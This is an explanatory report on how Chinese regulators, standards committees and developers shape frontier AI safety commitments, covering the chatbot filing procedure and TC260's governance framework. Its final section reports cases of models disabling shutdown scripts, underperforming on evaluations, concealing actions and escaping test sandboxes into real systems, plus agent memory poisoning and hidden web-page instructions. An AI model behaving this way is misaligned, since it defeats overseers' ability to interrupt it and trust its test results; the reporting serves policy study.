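# How Chinese state, academic and industry ties shape frontier AI safety commitments

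## Who makes AI safety rules and promises in China

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A frontier AI safety commitment is a developer's promise about the risks of those models' capabilities, for example to test whether a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or shows signs that people could lose control of it. Developers in both the United States and China have made such promises. Those in China work alongside a regulator that decides which chatbots may launch, a ministry with its own standards committee, and a state institute that tests models and manages an industry alliance.

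The fullest form of the promise is a frontier safety framework, a policy that a developer publishes about its own models. It lists the dangerous capabilities the developer tests for, sets a threshold for each, and commits the developer to a response if a model crosses one. The response might be tighter security around the model's parameters, limits on who can use it, or a delay until safeguards are ready. The best-known examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The idea reached Chinese institutions early. In March 2024, a state institute and Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, were collecting good practices from Chinese companies, and their list included policies of this kind. This account comes from *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked Chinese bodies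 whose work resembles that of the British and American AI safety institutes.

### The regulator, the ministry and their committees

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of online content, data and AI services. *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Asia Society's 2026 analysis of who would have to take part in talks on AI between China and the United States, places the CAC under the Communist Party's Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission. It lists Zhuang Rongwen, the CAC's head since 2018, as director of the commission's general office and a deputy head of the party's Propaganda Department. China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and propaganda, instead places the CAC directly under the Propaganda Department. Zhuang's overlapping posts probably explain the disagreement. In both accounts, the agency that approves chatbots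 answers to party bodies responsible for controlling information.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) both promotes and regulates the technology industry, and it approaches AI through industrial policy and technical standards. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute within the ministry, has tested AI products for outside companies since 2018. CAICT also manages the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA), a group of companies and universities through which Chinese developers signed safety commitments in December 2024.

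Most of China's AI safety standards come from National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) places TC260 under the CAC, along with CNCERT, the national cyber emergency centre, which warns of software vulnerabilities and attacks. The CAC guides TC260's drafting of AI documents, but the committee formally belongs to the Standardization Administration of China, the national standards body.

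Since December 2024 the MIIT has had its own standards committee, MIIT/TC1, which Xinhua's *China establishes technical committee to further AI standardization* (2024) describes as the first of its kind at the ministry. It writes industry standards on model evaluation, datasets, large language models and AI risk management, so its remit overlaps with TC260's. According to the news aggregator ChainCatcher (2024), CAICT provides the committee's secretariat. SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* describes a standard for testing AI in robots that was close to publication and that CAICT had already used in a first round of tests, which six companies completed. An institute that helps produce a standard and then sells or runs the test against it has considerable influence over an industry, even without the power to punish anyone.

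### Developers and their ties to the state

Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Baidu are large technology groups with several businesses besides AI models. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (long known as Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun are start-ups whose main business is their models. Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence are state-backed research institutions that train models and run evaluation platforms used by other developers. Shanghai AI Laboratory's stated purpose is to support the Chinese AI industry. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on the national-security risks of Chinese AI, counted at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable models as open weights, which anyone can download and run.

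"Ties to the state" can mean almost anything, so it helps to be concrete about what connects these organisations to it.

Money and ownership are the most obvious connection. Zhejiang's provincial government founded Zhejiang Lab, a computing research institution, in 2017. Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business, has been the lab's director since July 2023, according to Concordia AI's newsletter AI Safety in China.

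Companies also sit on the committees that draft the rules. The 41 members of the MIIT's committee include a general manager from Baidu, a Tencent vice president who heads its AI lab, the director of Huawei's standardisation department, and the vice president in charge of standardisation at Alibaba's cloud unit, according to TechNode's *China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). This arrangement gives the state technical knowledge and early support from companies, which get a say in the tests they will later have to pass.

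Some people who draft AI standards or advise the state also work at AI laboratories or universities. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, chairs the working group on AI safety that TC260 set up in March 2026. He therefore runs a laboratory that builds frontier models while leading the group that drafts national safety standards for them. Three vice-chairs come from CNCERT, CAICT and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes Xue Lan, a Tsinghua University professor and one of the figures behind the China AI Safety and Development Association, as an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet.

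Permission to operate is the strongest tie. Companies, including DeepSeek and Baidu, must file a generative AI service with the CAC before launching it to the public. Asia Society calls this filing the primary clearance mechanism for such services.

The state also tests models through CAICT, which by March 2024 had evaluated more than 60 from over 30 organisations, including Huawei, Baidu, Zhipu and MiniMax. CAICT lists support for regulators among the purposes of its testing system, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* reports that, according to several experts, companies take part largely for commercial reasons, because a good score helps to sell the product.

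### One word for safety and security

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Safety is about accidents and, for AI, loss of control, while security is about attacks and the stability of the state and society. On the title page of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), *anquan* becomes "Safety" in the document's name and the "security" in "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name. Some translators print both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

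*Anquan* covers a wide range of risks. Under AI's inherent *anquan* risks, TC260 lists models that deceive their evaluators, poisoned training data, and countries that use export controls to cut off the supply of chips. An English reader would file these under AI safety, cybersecurity and trade policy respectively. CAICT's 2024 safety benchmark was similarly broad. It tested models for "anti-human inclinations", and its "bottom lines and red lines" category covered politically sensitive and illegal content, although the name sounds like a list of catastrophic capabilities.

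Analysts of Chinese policy draw different conclusions from this. China Media Project argues that the apparent agreement between Chinese and Western developers is partly an illusion. Its main evidence is a 2025 standard for generative AI services that lists 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 commitments had input into that standard, so they presumably knew what *anquan* meant to the regulator when they promised it. Sheehan and Singer agree that control of political content has driven the binding rules so far, and they expect it to remain the priority. They also point out that TC260's 2025 framework discusses chemical, biological and nuclear misuse and loss of human control in more depth than its predecessor did, which is hard to explain if *anquan* meant only censorship.

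Both can be right, because the meaning of "safety" now includes frontier risks as well as what it covered before. An English reader therefore learns very little from a Chinese promise of "safety testing" without knowing what the testers asked the model. "Controllable", also common in Chinese policy documents, needs the same care, since officials often seem to mean national control over the technology rather than whether anyone can stop a particular system.

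### From law to pledge

Chinese rules on AI come in several grades of legal force, and companies' promises sit at the bottom.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Binding? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | The national legislature | Yes | Cybersecurity Law, which now has a clause on AI |
| Department rule | One or more ministries or agencies | Yes | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) |
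| Mandatory national standard | State standards authorities | Yes | Labelling of AI-generated content (2025) |
| Recommended standard | State standards authorities or a ministry | Not by itself | Basic security requirements for generative AI services (2025) |
| Guidance document | Usually a standards committee | No | TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Voluntary pledge | Companies, often through an alliance | No | AIIA commitments (December 2024) |

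The entries at the top of the table barely address frontier risk. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law created no new legal requirements, as AI Safety in China noted when the law passed. China has no general AI law. Two groups of legal scholars have been drafting proposals for one, and both expanded their coverage of extreme risks in early 2026, but it is unclear whether the legislature will take up the proposals.

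Most binding requirements come from department rules. The Interim Measures require providers to uphold core socialist values and to prevent output that incites subversion of state power or damages the national image. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State-Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* describes these duties as central to the design of the Chinese system. The CAC is not the only body that issues such rules. In April 2026, the MIIT and nine other institutions issued final measures on ethics review for AI, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*.

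The Standardization Law distinguishes mandatory standards, which companies must follow, from recommended ones, which the state only encourages them to adopt. Every industry standard is recommended, including everything the MIIT's new committee writes. In practice, though, a company that wants to launch will meet a recommended standard if the CAC uses that standard to judge its filing.

A text can lose its language on frontier risks as it moves up the table from technical guidance to national standard. In February 2024, TC260 published technical guidance on testing generative AI. Its general principles encouraged companies to attend to long-term risks such as deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, though it set no tests for them. When the committee began turning the guidance into a national standard, the first draft left that language out. AI Safety in China reported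 that the final versions of the first national AI security standards, in 2025, covered only current harms. This is only one case, and drafters may simply have dropped what they didn't yet know how to test. Still, it suggests that the weight of a passage about loss of control in a Chinese document depends on which row of the table the document belongs to.

Guidance can move up the table quickly. In January 2025, four months after its first framework, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force within the year. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn guidance into binding requirements much faster than the United States does. This also lets the CAC keep its influence without passing new hard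 law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Pledges also contribute to standard-setting. The pledge that the AIIA drafted for the industry in 2019 included a promise to take part in writing standards.

### Many agencies, no frontier evaluator

According to Asia Society's analysis, several state bodies besides the CAC and the MIIT have a role in AI. The National Development and Reform Commission handles planning and investment, and the Ministry of Science and Technology funds research. The Foreign Ministry speaks for China abroad but lacks the rank and technical staff to direct anyone at home. The Ministry of Public Security enforces network security, the Ministry of State Security covers intelligence threats, and the army has its own channel for tracking commercial AI. Different members of the party's top leadership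 oversee different parts of this work. Cai Qi, Xi Jinping's chief of staff, is connected to the CAC through the commission above it, while Ding Xuexiang oversees science and economic planning. Asia Society thinks Xi has divided responsibility for AI on purpose.

When OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, spread quickly in China in early 2026, several bodies responded, each within its own remit. On February 5 the MIIT's vulnerability database warned about certain versions of it. In mid-March CNCERT warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make it leak data. A week later the Ministry of State Security published its own guidance, the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", which passed a million views on one social network. TC260 drafted a practice guide, and the AIIA began testing cloud providers. No single body was responsible for all of these warnings and guides.

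This arrangement suits insecure software, which several agencies already know how to deal with, much better than it suits frontier risk. Asia Society finds that most institutions able to test models lack authority, that those with authority lack the specialised skill, and that "Beijing still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". The China AI Safety and Development Association doesn't fill that role, since it is a network of existing institutions and does no testing of its own. Asia Society sees much the same gap in Washington, where the government's main body for testing models can't block a release. In China, the gap affects how far a company's safety commitment can be relied on. A company that files a chatbot knows which agency will judge it, but if it promises to watch for loss of control, it is hard to say which agency would notice a broken promise, let alone act on it.

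Interest in AI safety is growing at the top of the Chinese state. In September 2026 the Minister of State Security, Chen Yixin, called for a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). His call adds a powerful ministry to those claiming a role in AI safety. Two months earlier, the authorities had started to build a state-led safety benchmark for AI models. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) gives data leaks and hallucinations as examples of the concerns, which are very different from weapons or loss of control.

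## The mandatory filing of generative AI services

Filing lets the Chinese state stop an AI product before the public sees it. Its legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the CAC and six other agencies issued in July 2023 and which took effect that August.

### Which services must file

The Interim Measures apply to anyone who uses generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China, either directly or through a programming interface (API). They exempt companies, universities and research institutes that build or use the technology without offering it to the public. A laboratory could therefore train the most capable model in the country and use it internally without filing anything.

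This exemption makes sense for content rules, since nobody outside the laboratory reads the output, but much less sense for frontier risks. Thieves can steal a model's parameters before launch, and developers can lose control of a model while testing it. Internal work does face some oversight, although a company's own committee can do the first review. According to AI Safety in China, the MIIT's ethics measures of April 2026 require companies to set up committees that review AI projects before they proceed, and certain high-risk projects need a further round of expert review.

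Some public services are exempt from filing too, because Article 17 requires it only of those with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a survey of China's AI rules by the lawyers 解, 任 and 周, explains that the same test already decided who had to file under the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms. China Briefing's *How to Interpret China’s First Effort to Regulate Generative AI Measures* suggests that regulators mean services where people can express views or join in activities, such as forums and blogs. The requirement clearly covers a general-purpose chatbot, but probably not a tool that sorts invoices.

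Providers have other duties after launch. The Interim Measures make them responsible, as producers, for the content their models generate. A provider that discovers illegal output must stop it, retrain the model and report the matter to the authorities. It must also explain its training data and algorithms to inspectors who ask. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take "technical measures" against it, which in practice means blocking it.

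### From the provincial office to the national one

Article 17 mentions only a security assessment and the filing of algorithms. *AI Safety in China* (2025), Concordia AI's review of the previous year, says that in practice the procedure "resembles a licensing regime".

Suppose a start-up in Hangzhou has built a chatbot, Lantern, on its own model. The company first assesses Lantern's safety or pays an outside firm to do it. If it does the work itself, its legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for legal compliance must all sign the report, though one person may hold two of these posts. These rules come from TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document usually known as TC260-003.

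The company then applies to the cyberspace authority of its province, Zhejiang. Regulators get access to Lantern before launch and check its performance for themselves. According to Concordia AI, both the provincial authority and the national CAC must approve the service.

Products that call someone else's filed model, for example through an API, need only register with the local cyberspace office, which is a lighter procedure than filing. TC260-003 requires anyone who builds on a third party's foundation model to use a filed one, so a start-up can't avoid filing by putting a Chinese interface on an unfiled foreign model. The Cyberspace Administration of China's latest notice of filed services, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), requires live products to show prominently which model they use and that model's filing number, or their own registration number.

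### Testing an invented chatbot

TC260-003 set the tests in February 2024. Since November 2025, a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same subjects with almost the same numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China published it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), and its introduction lists supporting filing as one of its purposes.

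Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- Eight concern "socialist core values". They include inciting people to subvert the state, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading false information.
- Nine are kinds of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, sex, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or revealing trade secrets.
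- Seven are violations of other people's rights, including privacy, reputation, and physical and mental health.
- Two are inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive services such as medical information.

Lantern's developers start with the training data. Before they collect from a source, such as a website, they check a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy" information, they must not collect from the source. They check again after collecting. They also need a list of at least 10,000 banned or suspect keywords, which they should update every week.

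Next, the company writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. These minimums add up to 1,130 questions, and the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it likes.

Two smaller banks, of at least 500 questions each, test refusals. One contains questions that Lantern should refuse. The other contains questions that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, beliefs, culture, history and "heroic martyrs". The second bank is needed because the easiest way for a chatbot to avoid political trouble is to refuse to discuss politics at all. To pass, Lantern has to discuss the Chinese political system in terms that the regulator accepts.

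The table shows the minimum samples and targets, with invented results for Lantern.

| What the testers check | Minimum sample | Target | Lantern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% clean | 3,884 clean (97.1%), pass |
| Training data, by software | 10% of all data | At least 98% clean | 98.6% clean, pass |
| Answers, by hand | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 938 clean (93.8%), pass |
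| Answers, by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% clean | 951 clean (95.1%), pass |
| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% | 288 refused (96%), pass |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% | 21 refused (7%), fail |

Lantern fails on the last line because it refused 21 of the 300 harmless questions, and the limit is 5%, or 15. Its other results are good, but under the 2025 standard a model's output complies only if it meets every target. The engineers loosen Lantern's filter and test again. This time it refuses only 13 of the harmless questions (4.3%). It also refuses slightly fewer of the questions it should refuse, 286 out of 300 (95.3%), but that is still one more than the minimum, so Lantern passes.

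The 90% target is much easier to meet because it is an average over all 31 risks. If the question bank has 2,000 questions and only the minimum 20 on privacy, a sample of 1,000 will contain about ten privacy questions. Lantern could reveal someone's personal details in all ten answers and lose just one percentage point.

A failed test doesn't necessarily end the application. TC260-003 allows a company to report that it meets the requirements "partially" if it explains the shortfall and describes either an equally effective measure or a plan to comply. Regulators can then weigh that explanation against what they saw when they tried the model.

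### What the tests leave out

None of these tests measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer system, or whether its developers could lose control of it. TC260-003 warned of such risks but included no tests for them, and the 2025 standard left the warning out.

Some requirements in the 2025 standard are less relevant to frontier safety than they sound. Developers must audit their code, look for backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour) and monitor users' input for attacks. These measures protect Lantern from hackers but don't measure how well Lantern itself could hack other systems.

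Weapons are a less clear-cut case. A tester could reasonably classify a question about making a bomb under "promotion of terrorism" and check that Lantern refuses to answer. But this only shows that Lantern turns down a direct request. A frontier evaluation would measure how much the model could help someone who got past the refusal. Testers would have to give it difficult technical tasks and have specialists judge the results.

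The procedure is only partly political. It also covers discrimination, privacy, copyright and medical accuracy, which are ordinary consumer protection concerns, and a Western regulator would recognise most of them. The 2025 standard also requires providers to let users opt out, in no more than four clicks, of having their conversations used for training. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published the English translation, considers it unclear whether the stricter measures are enforceable in an industry with fierce competition and rapid releases.

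### Filings and penalties

By the end of 2024, 302 services had completed filing, 238 of them that year. Another 446 followed in 2025, bringing the total to 748, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The Cyberspace Administration of China announced in November that the total had reached 1,245 by October 31, 2026, and that local offices had registered a further 955 applications that call filed models. New filings rose from an average of about 20 a month in 2024 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

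This growth could mean that the procedure has become routine, that more companies want to launch chatbots, or both. It does show that filing hasn't closed the market to newcomers. The CAC's notice doesn't include the number of rejected or withdrawn applications, so it is impossible to say how often the tests keep a product off the market.

The Interim Measures contain no fines of their own. Under Article 21, regulators apply existing laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and scientific progress. Where those laws don't cover an offence, regulators can issue a warning, criticise the company publicly or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. Police and prosecutors can act if a provider has committed a public-order offence or a crime.

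The best measure of enforcement comes from a campaign the CAC ran in 2026 against what it called "chaos" in AI applications. *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree, reports that in the first phase regulators took action against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than six million items of illegal information. The number of products is more than six times the total number of services that had filed or registered by October. Some may have been minor tools or features that never needed to file, but the gap suggests that much of the market operates outside the procedure.

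These totals don't separate products that were never filed from those that were filed and later produced banned content. The campaign can't have punished anyone for failing a frontier safety test, because filing doesn't include one.

### What companies got out of the companion rules

Binding rules can change between draft and final version, as the CAC's rules on AI companions did. AI companions are services that maintain an emotional relationship with the user, as a virtual friend or partner would. The CAC and four other agencies published the final rules in April 2026, effective July 15.

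The December 2025 draft covered all "human-like" AI. The final rules cover only services that offer "continuous emotional interaction", and they exempt tutoring bots and productivity assistants. The draft also required a person to take over the conversation in high-risk situations, for example when a user talked about suicide. An app with millions of users would have needed trained staff on duty day and night, and a reliable way of deciding when to alert them. According to AI Safety in China, the final text instead requires the provider to "take necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. The newsletter had predicted that regulators would drop requirements that the industry would find hard to implement at scale, and it concludes that they did.

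Comparing the two drafts can't prove who asked for these changes, but they all suited the companies. The changes on children did not, since the final text bans virtual partners and virtual family members for minors, requires parental consent for users under 14, and replaces the draft's single mode for minors with several for different ages. So the companies seem to have influenced decisions about what was practicable, but to have had much less influence where the regulator had a firm aim.

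The filing standard changed in a similar way, on a smaller scale. Under TC260-003, providers were to act against a user who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day, for instance by suspending the service. The 2025 standard, whose drafting organisations include DeepSeek, MiniMax, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud, lets each provider choose the number.

### Why there is still no general AI law

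China has deliberately regulated AI one application at a time, with separate rules for recommendation algorithms, synthetic media, chatbots and companions. In the Legal Daily interview *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026), whose headline calls for putting innovation and development first, Zhi Zhenfeng of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences describes the approach as starting with "small, fast, agile" legislation and building a full system later. In July 2024, according to Concordia AI, an official of the national legislature had similarly favoured flexible use of existing rules and minor new laws.

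Government plans have mentioned a general AI law for years. The State Council's May 2024 legislative plan described the law as "under preparation". Its May 2026 plan called for faster work on a comprehensive law for the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature's more cautious plan, published the same day, listed AI among the projects it might review if circumstances allowed. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* reported that the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, promised on July 31 to speed up the law. The commission repeated the promise on November 3, and there was still no national AI law when Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) covered that announcement.

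Legal scholars have already drafted AI laws of their own. A group at Nanjing University published a draft in April 2026, after earlier ones from the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and the China University of Political Science and Law, and Caixin has since covered a fourth from Zhejiang University. The scholars disagree about what such a law is for. The first two drafts run to about 30 pages each and are meant to regulate AI comprehensively. The Nanjing draft has 13 pages of principles and leaves the detail to later regulations. It would ban some uses outright, such as terrorism and large-scale unlawful surveillance, and put extra duties on high-risk ones. Its list of capabilities that might cause "systemic risk" includes social mobilisation and large-scale dissemination, which are much closer to the CAC's filing test than to a frontier safety framework.

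Opponents think any such law would come too early. AI Safety in China reported that two April 2026 articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" and that a systematic law would be too rigid for such a fast-changing technology. But the official newspaper China Daily, covering the state security minister's call for a risk-control system, observed that AI was outpacing existing laws.

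The 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law doesn't fill the gap, since its clause on AI only provides for better risk monitoring and state support for research. The revision's general provisions may matter more to developers, because Article 21 of the Interim Measures relies on the Cybersecurity Law for penalties.

### Could filing cover frontier risks?

Filing already gives the state several things that a regulator of frontier AI would want. Officials can use a model before the public does, inspectors can demand explanations of how it works, named managers sign for its safety, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) can withhold approval. The CAC has also applied the procedure to new kinds of product without waiting for a general law. According to the CAC, the services that completed filing in September and October 2026 included three that run on mobile phones and one AI companion.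 Replacing TC260-003 with a national standard took less than two years. If the authorities decided that chatbots must pass a test on biological weapons, they could impose it through filing.

The other view is that filing is mainly censorship, with some consumer protection. The test standard supports this view because its largest keyword quotas are for political content. The results of the 2026 campaign also support it, because regulators measured them partly by the number of items of information removed. On this view, the CAC is good at judging text and has shown little interest in judging anything else.

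The second view describes the present system better, but the first is right about the power it creates. The tests, however, would be of little use for frontier risks. If TC260 added biological weapons as a thirty-second risk, with 20 questions in the bank, a model could answer all of them dangerously and still reach 90%. Even a perfect score would only show that the model refused. A useful test would need its own limit and people qualified to judge the answers, and China has no agency with a clear mandate to provide them.

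It would also have to begin earlier, since developers don't have to file a model that never becomes a public service. In November, the planning agency promised safety standards and ethical guidelines for the whole life cycle of AI, alongside the general law, according to Caixin. If those standards are binding and cover training and internal use, they would apply to the models that the Interim Measures exempt.

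## The AI Safety Governance Framework, from version 1.0 to 3.0

The frontier risks that filing leaves out appear in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a separate document from TC260, the committee that wrote the filing tests. TC260 has published a version every September since 2024. The third version, which no company is obliged to follow, covers models that resist shutdown, hide their abilities from testers and break into outside computers.

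### How the framework is built

Unlike a developer's frontier safety framework, TC260's document gives general advice to everyone in China who builds, sells, runs or uses AI, and to the officials who supervise them. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the official announcement of the third version, describes a method unchanged since the first: classify the risks, respond with technology, then govern comprehensively. TC260 lists the risks, sets out technical countermeasures for each group of them, adds measures for government and industry, and finishes with safety guidelines.

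Version 3.0 divides AI risks into three groups. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as when a model generates false information or an attacker poisons its training data. Application risks come from how people use AI, and include badly managed agents and automated hacking. Secondary risks are the effects on society, such as disruption to social structures and ethics. They also include the possibility that AI escapes human control.

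Weapons are one example of how version 1.0 pairs a risk with countermeasures. It lists the danger that AI could help non-experts design, make and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Under its technical measures, developers should keep sensitive data from those fields out of the training set, and providers should limit functions that customers could abuse and trace what their systems are used for. Version 1.0 sets no test for whether a model can give such help, and no result at which stronger safeguards become compulsory.

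In the Chinese text of version 3.0, the list of risks takes up eleven pages and the technical countermeasures take up six. The measures against all the secondary risks, including the loss of human control, fit on one page.

### Versions 1.0 and 2.0

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* on September 9, 2024. The introduction presents the framework as a way to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's 2023 proposal for international cooperation on AI. TC260 supplied the English translation itself, so it clearly wanted foreign readers. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* called the framework China's first of its kind and found its treatment of frontier risks substantial.

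In that version, TC260 listed loss of control among the ethical risks and described it as a possible future in which AI acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with people for power. The description oddly combines self-copying, which a laboratory can test for, with self-awareness, which has no agreed test.

Version 1.0 also proposed that the state register AI systems whose computing power or reasoning ability passed a threshold. That would have been a frontier rule in the full sense, because it would have covered powerful models before their public release. TC260 didn't give a number for the threshold.

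The second version followed on September 15, 2025. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, describes the change as a move from a static list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. The new guidelines therefore follow the stages of research, deployment, operation and use, whereas those in the first version addressed groups such as developers and service providers. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, this leaves fewer gaps because the advice now follows the order in which companies develop a product.

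Version 2.0 made secondary risks a separate group and added a fifth principle, on trustworthy use and preventing loss of control. It also explained the weapons risk more fully. General training data contains a good deal of basic nuclear, chemical and biological science, and a model that can also search for more might help extremists put it together, weakening existing controls on such knowledge. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, China's arms control white paper of the same autumn flagged the combination of AI and dual-use chemicals, which have both civilian and military uses, but didn't address other weapons that AI might help to build.

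Open models also received more attention in the second version. In 2024 TC260 was mainly concerned that a flaw in a shared foundation model would spread to every product built on it. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the second version also covers deliberate misuse, since a criminal who downloads a model can retrain it.

| | 1.0 (September 2024) | 2.0 (September 2025) | 3.0 (September 2026) |
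|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future, listed under ethics | A principle of its own | The same principle, plus reported cases |
| Open models | Flaws spread to other products | Criminals can adapt them | Users can remove safeguards, and developers can't update every copy |
| Agents | No separate category | No separate category | A category and a long appendix |
| Guidelines arranged by | Group of people | Stage of the life cycle | Stage of the life cycle |

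### Five levels of risk

Version 2.0 also introduced five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. Assessors choose a level based on where the system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is deployed. TC260 kept these three dimensions in version 3.0, where the level is supposed to determine how strong the countermeasures are.

Suppose the company behind Lantern, the invented chatbot that eventually passed its filing tests, sells an agent to a provincial electricity company. The agent forecasts demand and switches power between districts without waiting for an engineer to approve each decision. It scores badly on the first dimension because hospitals and water pumps depend on the electricity supply, on the second because it plans and acts by itself, and on the third because the network serves 50 million people.

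"Major" would be a reasonable grade. An assessor might choose "extremely serious" if engineers could no longer take over by hand, while another could cite the company's long record of safe automation and choose "considerable". The framework offers principles for grading but no formula for resolving such disagreements, which is presumably why TC260 wanted a separate grading standard.

The grade also depends on the system's design. If an engineer had to approve every switch, the agent would have much less autonomy and the risk would fall. If Lantern only answered customers' questions about their bills, it would probably count as low or moderate risk, even with the same model and 50 million customers.

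This grading works well for products but less well for frontier models, because two of its three dimensions describe how people use a system. A new model that only its developer's staff can use has no public users and no application yet, so only its intelligence would raise its risk grade. A frontier safety framework starts with what the model can do, because a model that can design a pathogen is dangerous even if only ten people have access to it.

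### Reported misbehaviour in version 3.0

TC260 released version 3.0 on September 14, 2026, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week in Jinan. According to its preface, the main change since the previous year is that AI has moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

The fifth principle now lists out-of-control agents as a prominent risk. It calls for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "always remains under human control". Control here means people's ability to interrupt a running system, not national control over the technology.

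TC260's list of inherent risks includes models that depart from expected behaviour. To finish a task, a model may break rules, take unauthorised permissions and outside resources, and bypass safeguards. It may also deceive its evaluators, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. In 2024, TC260 treated comparable behaviour as a speculative future risk, but now lists such behaviour with hallucination as a defect of existing models.

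A box on "unintended autonomous behaviour" describes three kinds of case:

- Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down, by rewriting or disabling the shutdown script.
- Some recognised that they were in an evaluation and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result.
- Some, trying to raise their test scores, used a flaw in the test environment to break out of it and intrude into real systems outside.

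The second case is especially awkward for regulators because almost everything else in the framework relies on testing. If a model performs worse because it recognises the test, its result is a poor measure of what it can do. According to the box, such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to interrupt a system.

TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and doesn't name the models or their developers, so readers can't check the details or tell whether any of the models were Chinese. The reliance on outside reports is consistent with the lack of a state body that evaluates frontier risks. Still, the third kind of case was topical. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) refers to recent incidents in which agents escaped test environments and breached other systems, and cites the new framework as evidence that Chinese policymakers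 recognise such risks.

### Agents, robots and cyberattacks

A second box covers cyberattacks that an AI system starts on its own. Version 3.0 distinguishes these from the more familiar problem of criminals using AI, which lets people with little skill order an attack in ordinary language. An autonomous attack may involve no criminal. For example, a company might ask an agent to collect sales figures, and the agent, lacking access to the server, might break in because that is the quickest way to complete the task.

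According to the box, such an attack has become possible because models have become better at programming and long-term planning, while users give agents access to networks and files and let them run programs. If the sandbox (the isolated environment in which an agent runs) and the monitoring are weak, a model's faulty reasoning can turn directly into action. TC260 adds that in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly carried out simulated multi-step attacks and got past the limits of their test environments. It says a severe case could lead to a large security incident without any warning.

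Most of the agent risks in the main text are less dramatic. Version 3.0 groups agent risks into four categories: identity and permissions, reasoning and planning, tool use, and memory. If an agent books business travel, for example, an attacker could steal its credentials, or its owner could give it access to far more of the company's accounts than it needs. The agent could misunderstand the request and plan the wrong trip. A booking tool could return poisoned data. A false instruction could remain in the agent's memory, and the agent could follow it on every later trip.

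The appendix on managing agent risks takes up nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese text, three times as many as the appendix on grading. Its length suggests that TC260 has responded quickly to the spread of agents since version 2.0.

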